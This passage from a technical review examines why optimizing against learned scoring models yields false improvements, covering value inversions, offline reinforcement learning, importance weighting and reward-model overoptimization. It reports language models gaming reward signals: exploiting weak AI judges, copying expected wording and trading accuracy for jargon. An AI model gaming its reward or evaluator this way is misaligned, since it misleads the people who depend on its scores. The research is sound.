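Some optimizers can also fail even when the model is accurate along their path. In the example with 100 hidden elements, suppose a search starts from the empty subset and tries adding one element. The model is exactly right about the empty subset and every one-element subset. All the one-element subsets are slightly worse, so the search stops and misses the minimum. It would have stopped there with the true function too. The three theorems avoid this problem because they cover optimizers that are known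 to perform well when they have the true values or slopes.

Qian and colleagues present their theorems as motivation for their practical method, not as proof of it. The method links recorded designs into paths from low scores to higher ones, trains a generative model on these paths and uses the model to propose new designs. On five tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of design problems, its average rank of 3.1 was the best among 25 methods. The ranking used the true score of the best of each method's 128 proposals. This result therefore shows that the method is useful to someone who can test 128 designs, but not that the model was accurate along the search path.

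### Value inversions

In problems that involve a sequence of actions, the scoring model may be a *world model*, which predicts the next state after each action. A planner can use it to estimate any policy's *value*, meaning the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards discounted. Write J(π) for the true value of policy π and J′(π) for the value the world model predicts. A *value inversion* is a pair of policies π and π′ for which

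J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, however close its predictions are. A model that overestimates the value of every policy by 10 still ranks them correctly, so it isn't exploitable, while a model with tiny errors can be if those errors reverse the order of two policies.

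The central theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. A policy is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. The set of available policies must contain an *open subset*, meaning it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, and all sufficiently small adjustments to that policy. The true and predicted values must each vary between policies, and they must not put all the policies in the same order. Under these conditions, a value inversion always exists.

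The proof compares the directions in which the true value and the predicted value rise fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. The true value rises by 1 per unit of the first and doesn't depend on the second, while the predicted value rises by 1 per unit of either. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 increases the true value by 0.01 and reduces the predicted value by 0.01, so the old and new policies form an inversion. Such a change exists wherever the two values have nonzero gradients that don't point the same way.

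In the remaining case, the slopes agree throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the slopes of two such functions agree in a small region, they agree everywhere, so the two values rank all policies identically.

The theorem's title is broader than its content, because "imperfect" here means that the model orders the policies incorrectly. Two different orderings either contradict each other about some pair or differ only in which policies they treat as tied, and the theorem rules out the second case. A model with inaccurate probabilities can still order a restricted set of policies correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the model mixes the true probabilities of three states with 30% pure chance, but it still correctly orders all the policies that take the first action with the same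 probability in every state.

An inversion may also be too small to matter. The theorem applies even to the set of policies whose values are within a small amount of the best, so considering only good policies does not remove inversions. But if every candidate policy has a true value within 0.01 of the best, choosing the wrong one reduces the true value by at most 0.01.

The theorem also does not apply to a short list of candidate policies, because such a list contains no open subset. For finite lists, the paper gives a three-policy counterexample to the general guarantee that some world model orders the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. In that counterexample, however, every possible world model puts the three policies in the same order, so none could mislead anyone choosing among them.

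### The safe horizon

The same paper gives a condition that rules out large inversions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest inversion one is willing to tolerate. An inversion counts as larger than ε only if the true values differ by more than ε in one direction and the predicted values differ by more than ε in the other. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, over all combinations of state and action. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the previous step's, the *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ). No inversion can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

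H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this *safe horizon* is (2 + √400)/2 = 11.

The formula rests on a bound from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. When the rewards are known and the effective horizon is h, the error in any policy's predicted value is at most

B = h − h/[1 + (h − 1)δ].

An inversion larger than ε requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. That can't happen if B is no larger than ε. At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

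An example with two states reaches this limit. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the second gives 0 forever. In reality, action a always stays in the first state, and action b has a 1% chance per step of moving to the second. The world model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing a has a value of 11 and always choosing b has a value of 10, but the model predicts the reverse. It therefore predicts that switching from a to b gains 1, when the switch actually loses 1.

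The possible damage grows quickly with the horizon. With the same δ of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, an inversion can reach almost 50 out of a maximum value of 100. Limiting it to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0001, so a horizon roughly ten times as long requires an error one hundredth as large.

Older versions of the bound grow even faster. At a horizon of 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the older formula allows an error of 9,990, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr explain that the earlier proofs count another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the true and predicted distributions still share, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, or 37% after 100 steps. Their bound at a horizon of 1,000 is about 909, which is below the maximum possible error but still too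 large to be reassuring.

Low-density regions matter because δ is the worst error anywhere, not an average over the data distribution. If the data-collecting policy never tried one action in one state, a flexible model could be completely wrong about the result. Then δ = 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or 2 when ε = 1, however many records cover the other cases. Even for an action that leads to one of two equally likely states, estimating the probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 observations. The guarantee needs comparable precision for every action in every state, including the rarest.

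For the same reason, the safe horizon can be far too cautious. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with actual inversions in three-state problems with an effective horizon of 10. One world model had δ = 0.64 and a largest inversion of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. Another had a larger δ, 0.81, but its largest inversion was only 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. δ doesn't reflect how often the policies reach the badly modelled cases or how much reward depends on them.

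## How large is the false improvement in experiments?

A worst-case bound can be many times larger than the error a real system makes, so experiments are needed to find out how large false improvements tend to be. A complete measurement includes both the gain that the scoring model predicted for a policy and the gain that appeared when that policy ran. The experiments below use robot rewards, game scores and exam accuracy, which have no common unit. Asking what made the gap between predicted and actual gains grow or shrink within each experiment is therefore more useful than ranking the gaps by size.

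### Learning from another agent's data

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* learns which actions earn the most reward, usually by trying them. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested agents that could learn only from another agent's records. The main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains one network to estimate the value of each action and a second to choose actions that the first rates highly.

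The experiments used three kinds of data. In the first experiment, one agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and a new agent then learned from the complete record. In the second, two agents trained side by side on the same growing record, but only one of them chose the actions. In the third, a fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

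The agent learning from records did much worse than the agent that produced them in all three experiments. When the two trained side by side, the gap was large in every trial, although they learned from identical data. Fujimoto and colleagues also checked the value estimates by running the new policy from 100 recorded situations and adding up the discounted rewards it earned. The estimates were unstable and diverged in some runs. Even when trained on expert data, the agent never learned the task, because its value network overrated actions the expert had not taken and the agent soon began choosing them.

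A small example from the same paper produces this error without any noise or neural network. It has two states. In the first, action A earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second, action B earns 0 and leads back to the first. The data contain only these two moves, which together are the best policy. If each step's reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the previous step's, alternating between the two moves is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3, from the first state.

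The learner estimates an action's value in an unfamiliar state from that action's value in recorded states. It has one record of each action, so it values A at 50.3 and B at 49.7 everywhere, and it chooses A in both states. But in the second state, A earns nothing and the agent stays in that state. The policy therefore earns 1 and then 0 forever, although the model predicted a value of 50.3. The model's values for the two recorded moves are exactly right, so testing it on more data from the old policy would reveal no error.

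Better coverage can prevent the failure. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour in two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. Random actions cover most of what can happen in such small problems.

More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, trained another algorithm on expert records of a simulated running robot. Every run failed, and increasing the number of records from 10,000 to 100,000 did not fix the problem. Additional expert records mostly repeat what the expert does and contain little about the actions it avoids. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar failures on Atari video games, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

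### Bootstrapping and extrapolation

These failures may occur because errors spread through *bootstrapping*, in which a value network trains on its own estimates. The network may also extrapolate badly to actions that are rare in the data, even without bootstrapping. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) aimed to distinguish these two explanations in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

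"The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes experiments with pairs of agents on 57 Atari games, an arrangement called *tandem* learning. The active agent played the game, and the passive agent trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The two networks had the same design but different random starting weights. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. They tended to agree on the value of the active agent's usual actions and disagree more about the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew as training went on.

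Ostrovski and colleagues then changed parts of the setup, mostly on four of the games.

| Change | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active agent's value estimates instead of its own | The extra overestimation disappears, but most of the performance gap remains |
| It starts as an exact copy of a trained active agent, then trains on data from that fixed policy | Performance collapses in all but the easiest games |
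| It starts as a copy and learns to predict recorded total rewards, without bootstrapping | Performance collapses as badly |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |
| It shares all but the last layer of the active agent's network | It performs as well as the active agent |

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bad extrapolation causes the problem and bootstrapping amplifies it. In the first row, the passive agent no longer predicted unusually high values without its own bootstrapping, but it still played badly. It can choose badly without inflated predictions because it only has to rank a rarely tried action slightly above the right one.

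The gap also narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, because the data then included more of the actions it would otherwise avoid. Making the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action had little effect, because this added unpredictability but no new kinds of action.

Making networks more flexible had mixed effects. On simpler control tasks, wider networks tended to have smaller gaps and deeper networks larger ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a wide network is less likely to treat rare actions like common ones. If so, a network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how badly it will extrapolate.

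The amount and variety of data may explain why an earlier study by Rishabh Agarwal and others had much more success with fixed Atari data. That study used the whole record of an agent's training, 200 million steps, while the tandem agents used only the latest million. When Ostrovski and colleagues extended the passive agent's record to four million steps, its performance still declined, though mostly more slowly.

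Later work found that overestimation does not always persist throughout training. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) examined TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model and collects new data as it trains. They cite recent work by Lin and others, which found that TD-MPC2 overestimates values, especially for robots with many joints, because its planner collects the data while its value function evaluates a different policy. In Spieler and Behnke's own runs on a simulated running dog, the gap between estimated and actual values was smaller, and the agent overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end. Algorithms for fixed data have also improved since the first failures, starting with BCQ, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions and which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same paper that reported those failures.

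### Reward-model overoptimization

Researchers can track how the gap between a language model's score and the quality of its answers develops as they optimize the model more strongly for the score. Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Overoptimization* occurs when the score keeps rising but the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

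Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the false improvement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its score, the *gold reward*, counted as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized the policy only for a smaller model's score, the *proxy reward*. They could compute both rewards for any answer, which would have been very expensive with human judges.

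They optimized the policy in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

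Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its data. In each formula, the α term produces the early gain and the β term produces the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward falls back to its starting level once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For example, if the gold reward peaked at n = 19, where the divergence is about 2, it would lose its whole gain by n ≈ 8,100, although the proxy reward would still be higher there than at n = 19.

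Ordinary noise doesn't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread for every answer, and gold rewards are also normally distributed. The share of the predicted gain that is real is then

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, half the predicted gain is false, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does. Since the gold reward fell in the experiments, the proxy's errors must have had some other form. The gold reward could fall if the errors were larger for unusual answers, as in the 100-action example, where the rarest actions had the noisiest scores.

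More comparisons generally led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same for both, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

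Some methods train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

### Measurements on newer language models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost as well, while growth proportional to M or √M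 fitted much worse.

Their theory explains why the peak might rise so slowly. Suppose that the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so learning about one answer reveals nothing about another. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. If every answer is a candidate for every prompt, the average real gain cannot exceed

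σ√[2 log(1 + 2M)].

This limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. A second limit, σ√(2K), applies to any policy whose KL divergence from the original is at most K. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2M), moving further from the original policy cannot raise the overall limit, whatever the proxy predicts. The independence assumption is unrealistic because real answers resemble one another, but the experiments matched the predicted square-root-of-log growth.

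*Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows complete training runs in which models earn rewards by meeting the criteria on a grading checklist. In a medical run, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score on unfamiliar test questions peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap reached 44 points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%. The medical policy therefore lost only a few points of real quality, but its proxy score greatly overstated how good its answers were. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

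*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger loss in a model trained to answer legal questions. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points over the whole run. The model gave wrong answers to 141 questions it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

Early in training, between steps 15 and 45, the legal model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on a smaller test of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. Training software often reports KL divergence per word fragment, so the figure for a whole answer may be much larger. Even so, a small reported divergence did not rule out overoptimization.

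The source of the reward also matters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which language models trained on school mathematics passed an AI judge more often while their accuracy stayed flat. The paper's own results suggest that, within a model family, policies learn to exploit weaker judges faster. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares two proxies trained to imitate an expert model. Within 200 steps, policies overoptimized the proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores. The proxy that also learned from written feedback was more robust.

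Optimizing an inaccurate proxy sometimes leaves real quality unchanged instead of lowering it. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a rewritten prompt raised a model's score for matching reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to copy the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects, so the whole measured gain was false.

### Planning in learned world models

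Two checks from 2026 found little sign that a planner searching through a world model's predictions easily finds the model's errors. In the first, Spieler and Behnke used a planner that improves a proposed sequence of actions by following the slope of the predicted reward. They compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were small across three trained agents with ten test episodes each.

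Spieler and Behnke suggest two reasons. Their planner looked only 15 steps ahead, so prediction errors had little time to build up. It also carried out only the first action of each plan before observing the real outcome and planning again. A false prediction about step 10 may never affect the agent, which will have replanned several times by then.

Two other features of the design probably helped. The search started from actions proposed by a trained policy and improved only five candidate sequences, by one step each. That takes 75 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 120,000 for one rival planner, so the search had little chance to find unusual errors. The agent also gathered its own data during training, so it could learn that some actions that looked good were bad.

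The small difference between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot is also weak evidence about what would happen where the planner expected large rewards. The agent's average return on the task was only 147 out of a possible 1,000.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) provides a harder test because the data were fixed. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, using world models trained on about a million recorded steps per task. Younger compared four planners. Two sampled many action sequences and kept the best. The other two used slopes to improve a plan, which might make them better at finding errors in the model.

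All four planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts. The predicted return exceeded the actual return by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Each plan length had its own world model, so the increase may not come from the longer plans. The main slope-based planner, which started from a sampled plan, did not clearly overestimate more than the sampling planners, and Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more.

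An overestimate of 2 is still large for this task. In the easier of the two environments, the main planner averaged a total reward of only about 1.3 per episode with 10-step plans, although the optimism was measured over different steps. Younger attributes the optimism to the value network, which estimates the rewards that follow the end of the plan. This network is trained to predict values above the average recorded outcome, to approximate the value of the better actions in the data.

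If this raises the predicted returns of all plans by about the same amount, the agent still chooses the same plan. But comparing the predicted return with the old policy's recorded average would show a false improvement of about 2. The experiment also cannot show how much of the optimism comes from the value network alone, because all four planners searched for high predicted returns and may have exploited the model to a similar extent. Testing the same model on the old policy's actions, with no search, would help separate the value network's optimism from the effect of search.

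### What separates large gaps from small ones

The best-supported factor in the size of the false improvement is whether the learner sees the results of its own choices. The tandem study varied this directly, and the gap closed when half of the passive agent's data came from its own play. This factor may also help explain the difference between Hopper and Acrobot, since the Hopper agents could never test an action they had overrated, while the Acrobot agent could during training.

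Data can make up for a lack of such feedback only if it covers the alternatives the new policy might choose. The amount of data matters less when most of it repeats the same behaviour. For example, DDPG succeeded with 5,000 random steps on simple tasks but failed with a million expert steps on Hopper.

The gap also depends on how the errors vary between options. Younger's results are consistent with a roughly equal overestimate of every plan, which would leave the ranking intact. But in the legal model, the reward rose as accuracy fell, so further training made the answers worse. To distinguish these cases, one needs to know whether the error increases as the policy's score rises, not just the average error.

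The evidence on search and planning length is weaker because the experiments mostly measured the agents' performance, not the gap between predicted and actual returns. Spieler and Behnke varied the number of candidate plans, the number of improvement steps and the planning length one at a time on trained agents. Longer plans and more improvement steps sometimes lowered performance, possibly because the model was inaccurate. When Younger gave the sampling planners 128 times as many sequences on the same models, returns rose in three of four comparisons. Short plans with frequent replanning limit how long the agent relies on any one prediction, but replanning uses the same model each time, so the planner can repeat an error if that model keeps overrating the same action. The planning results also don't cover fixed data with many controls, the setting where the earlier failures suggest the largest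 gaps. Younger used fixed data, but the robot had only two controls, and Spieler and Behnke's return comparison used an agent that had collected its own data.

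## Can old data be reweighted to fit the deployed policy?

Before results from a policy's choices are available, the scoring model can be trained on old data, with more weight given to examples that resemble the cases the policy will produce. A density model estimates the distribution of the old data, and the policy determines the distribution of the new cases. Each old example is weighted by the ratio of its density under the new distribution to its density under the old one. This *importance weighting* helps if the old data include a reasonable number of the cases the policy will produce, so it is weakest in low-density regions, where the scoring model most needs correcting.

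### The weighted objective

Write p(x) for the probability of case x under the data distribution and q(x) for its probability under the deployed policy. Let L(x) be the scoring model's expected loss on that case. After deployment, the average loss will be the sum of q(x)L(x) over all cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the data distribution, so the old examples can estimate it. Training therefore minimises

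(1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ, with wᵢ = q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i and wᵢ is that example's *importance weight*. If self-employed people under 25 make up 0.1% of a lender's records but would make up 5% of the loans under a new rule, each of their records gets a weight of 50.

Averaged over possible datasets, the weighted loss equals the loss after deployment if two conditions hold. The old data distribution must give nonzero probability to every case the deployed policy can produce, because otherwise the probability ratio used as the weight is undefined. The relation between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same, as it does under covariate shift.

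Weights matter most for a model that cannot fit every case well. Bastani and colleagues' straight line, for example, predicted an outcome of 99.5 at full treatment strength, where the true outcome was 0. Because the data in that example are unlimited, the weights could keep only the strengths above 0.999 without losing precision. The outcomes there average about 5, so the refitted line would predict about 5 at full strength. That is below the old policy's average of 50, so the line would no longer predict a gain.

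The 100-action model has a separate average for each action, so it involves no such compromise. Reweighting gives all of an action's outcomes the same weight, which leaves that average unchanged, so the winning action keeps its false score of about 1.54. Importance weighting can correct misspecification, but it does not remove noise and often adds some.

### Effective sample size

Suppose outcomes vary independently with variance σ². A plain average of n outcomes has variance σ²/n, while the weighted average Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ has variance

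σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

Setting this equal to σ²/nₑ and solving for nₑ gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

nₑ = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, nₑ = n. If one example has almost all the weight, nₑ is close to 1, however large the dataset.

Full importance weights average 1 under the data distribution, so for large n the formula is roughly n divided by the average of w². Suppose each case is a single number x, the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy's cases follow one with mean μ and the same spread. The weight is then exp(μx − μ²/2), and the average of its square is exp(μ²). This gives

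nₑ ≈ n × exp(−μ²).

With 10,000 examples, the effective sample size is 3,679 when μ = 1, 183 when μ = 2 and 1.2 when μ = 3.

Small shifts in many features add up, because μ² is the sum of the squared shifts when the features are independent. A policy that moves each of ten features by one standard deviation reduces 10,000 examples to the equivalent of less than one. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies how the required sample size grows with the number of dimensions.

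The formula can be too pessimistic about a typical sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the number of examples needed is about exp(K), where K is the KL divergence of the policy's distribution from the data distribution. Here K = μ²/2, so about 90 examples are needed for μ = 3 and about 268,000 for μ = 5. A dataset of 10,000 examples can therefore still give a rough estimate at μ = 3. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two measures differ because rare, very large weights dominate the average of w², while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. By either measure, the data needed grow exponentially with the square of the shift.

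Computing the effective sample size from the data in hand can also greatly overestimate it. At μ = 3, the average of w² depends mainly on cases near x = 6, and only about one example in a billion lies beyond that point. A sample of 10,000 will almost never contain one, so the computed nₑ is typically around 40 instead of 1.2. The largest x in such a sample is usually about 3.8, and the computed nₑ does not account for the missing cases above that, which make up about a fifth of the policy's cases.

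### Flattening the weights

A common remedy is to *flatten* the weights by raising each one to a power α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at α = 0 they are all equal. In the normal example, flattening changes the effective sample size to n × exp(−α²μ²).

| Policy's mean (μ) | Effective sample size, full weights | Effective sample size, α = 0.2 | Mean that the flattened weights fit |
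|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,679 | 9,608 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 183 | 8,521 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 6,977 | 0.6 |

At μ = 3, flattening keeps about 70% of the effective data, but it introduces bias because the flattened weights are proportional to the correct weights for a different policy, one with mean αμ. The scoring model now fits cases centred on 0.6, while the deployed policy produces cases centred on 3. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) presents this kind of tempering as the alternative to collecting more data.

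### Autofocused oracles

Fannjiang and Listgarten built importance weighting into the search for new designs. Their scoring model, the *oracle*, predicts a property of a design, such as the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting. Their policy, the *search model*, is a probability distribution over designs that shifts towards those the oracle scores highly.

They describe the search as a game with two players. One player chooses the search model to maximise the oracle's estimated chance that a design meets some goal, such as a temperature above a threshold. The other chooses the oracle to minimise the *oracle gap*, which is the average, over the search model's designs, of

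|true chance of meeting the goal − oracle's estimated chance|.

If the gap is 0.05, the true success rate is within 0.05 of the predicted one. The designs can still be poor when the gap is small, since the oracle may correctly predict that most of them will fail.

Nobody can compute the gap without knowing the true chances, so Fannjiang and Listgarten minimise an upper limit on it. If the KL divergence between true and predicted outcomes averages at most ε over the search model's designs, the gap is at most √(ε/2). An ε of 0.02, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. The oracle with the lowest average divergence also gives the highest average log-probability to the designs' true outcomes. Those outcomes are unknown too, but importance weighting can estimate the average log-probability from old measurements.

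The procedure, *autofocusing*, runs as follows:

1. Fit a density model to the training designs, use a copy of it as the initial search model, and train the oracle with equal weights.
2. Draw designs from the search model and score them with the oracle.
3. Refit the search model so that it favours the high-scoring designs.
4. Weight each training example by its probability under the new search model divided by its probability under the density model.
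5. Retrain the oracle on the weighted examples and return to step 2.

No step collects a new measurement. The search model's probabilities are known exactly, but the density model is an estimate, and its errors distort the weights.

In a one-dimensional test, the training designs clustered around 3 and the best design was at 7. Fannjiang and Listgarten varied the spread of the designs and the noise in the measurements, and autofocusing improved the average result in every setting. It helped most when the data were moderately informative. When the designs were tightly clustered, a few runs did worse with autofocusing because the weights varied so much.

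### The superconductor experiments

In the main experiment, Fannjiang and Listgarten searched for materials with high critical temperatures, using a dataset of 21,263 superconductors. They fitted a normal distribution to the 80% of materials with critical temperatures below 73.8 K and drew 17,015 training designs from it. The oracle, a group of three neural networks, had a typical error of about 7 K on new designs from the same distribution.

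The experiment ran six search methods ten times each, with a fixed oracle and with autofocusing, and flattened the weights with α = 0.2. The table gives the median temperature of the designs the oracle placed in the top fifth, and its typical error on the designs the search produced.

| Search method | Median, fixed oracle | Median, autofocused | Error, fixed oracle | Error, autofocused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
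| CbAS | 51.5 K | 76.4 K | 17.2 K | 12.9 K |
| DbAS | 57.0 K | 78.9 K | 29.6 K | 24.5 K |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 K | 71.4 K | 7.4 K | 12.7 K |
| Feedback method | 49.2 K | 64.2 K | 17.5 K | 11.1 K |
| CEM-PI | 34.5 K | 67.0 K | 148.3 K | 29.4 K |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 K | 50.2 K | 27,493 K | 9,500 K |

Autofocusing raised the median for all six methods. The median for CbAS, which also keeps the search close to the training data, rose by 24.9 K. Few top designs beat the best training example, even with autofocusing. The share that did so rose from 0.11% to 3.78% with CbAS, and no method exceeded 4.4%.

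Reweighting worked poorly for CMA-ES. The fixed oracle's error was in the tens of thousands of degrees, although the highest temperature in the dataset is 138.3 K. Flattened weights reduced the error to 9,500 K, which is still too large for the predictions to be useful. With full weights, the error was 27,945 K and the median did not improve significantly. Fannjiang and Listgarten attribute this to the search moving freely away from the training data, which makes the weights very uneven. The other five methods still improved with full weights, though by less than with flattened ones.

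In reward-weighted regression, autofocusing led to better designs, although the oracle's error on them was higher. With the fixed oracle, the error of 7.4 K was about the same as on ordinary data, which suggests that the search had stayed close to designs like those in that data. Neither low error on a policy's own cases nor a small oracle gap is therefore enough to show that the policy is good.

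Nobody made the new materials, so the "true" temperatures in all these results are predictions from a set of decision trees that Fannjiang and Listgarten trained on the full dataset. The trees' typical error on held-out real materials was about 9.5 K, and it could be larger for designs unlike any in the dataset. The trees' training data included the best 20% of materials, which the oracle's did not, so the trees are a useful independent check. But the experiment shows only that the designs scored better under a model trained on more data.

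### Weighting the records of earlier policies

Reinforcement learning is an easier setting because the agent keeps collecting data as its policy changes. Agents often train a world model on data from all their past policies. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) found in *Live in the Moment* that such a model can have a low average error on this data but a much higher error on the current policy's behaviour.

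The method weights each past policy in inverse proportion to how much its choice of actions differs from the current policy's, and gives the current policy the largest weight. It does not calculate a probability ratio for each example. The weighting reduced the world model's error for the current policy on three simulated robots. The average return rose from 3,126 to 3,641 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 4,148 to 5,885 on a humanoid. Simply giving older data less weight produced returns of at most 3,383 on Hopper and 5,198 on the humanoid.

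Every policy contributed new data on its own behaviour, so these gains don't show that weighting works without such data. Wang and colleagues also warn that a world model focused on the current policy may generalise poorly, which could be a drawback in tasks that require exploration.

### Off-policy corrected reward models

The ratio is easy to calculate for language models, because a model assigns a known probability to every answer it might give. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used this ratio to retrain reward models without collecting new answers or judgments.

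Suppose a judge has compared two answers, a and b, from the starting policy π₀, and reinforcement learning has since produced a new policy π. The probability that the judge prefers a given answer in the pair is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio. The weight of the pair is

w = [π(a) × π(b)] / [π₀(a) × π₀(b)].

After a period of reinforcement learning, the method retrains the reward model with these weights and continues training the policy on the new rewards. Ackermann and colleagues argue that overoptimization is partly a misspecification problem, because the reward model that best fits π₀'s answers may not best fit π's.

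A small test supports this argument. The reward model had only four hidden units, each answer was a point in a two-dimensional square, and the starting policy spread its points widely. Ordinary training stalled, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. With full importance weights, two rounds of retraining brought the policy close to the best possible reward. The reward model was too simple to fit the whole square, and the data covered the places where the policy went.

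Long answers make the weights far more extreme. If π makes each of 100 word fragments 10% more likely than π₀ does, the ratio for one answer is about 14,000 and the weight for a pair of such answers is about 190 million. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it would be too large to be useful here.

They therefore flattened the weights with a power of 0.001, which reduces 190 million to 1.02. They also modified the ratio so that it could not exceed 10 before flattening, which limited every weight to at most 1.0023. The weighted data were almost the same as the unweighted data, since even a pair that the new policy makes a billion times less likely would keep a weight of about 0.98.

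Even so, the complete method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. On a summarization task judged by a larger reward model, it raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for one with 6.9 billion. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

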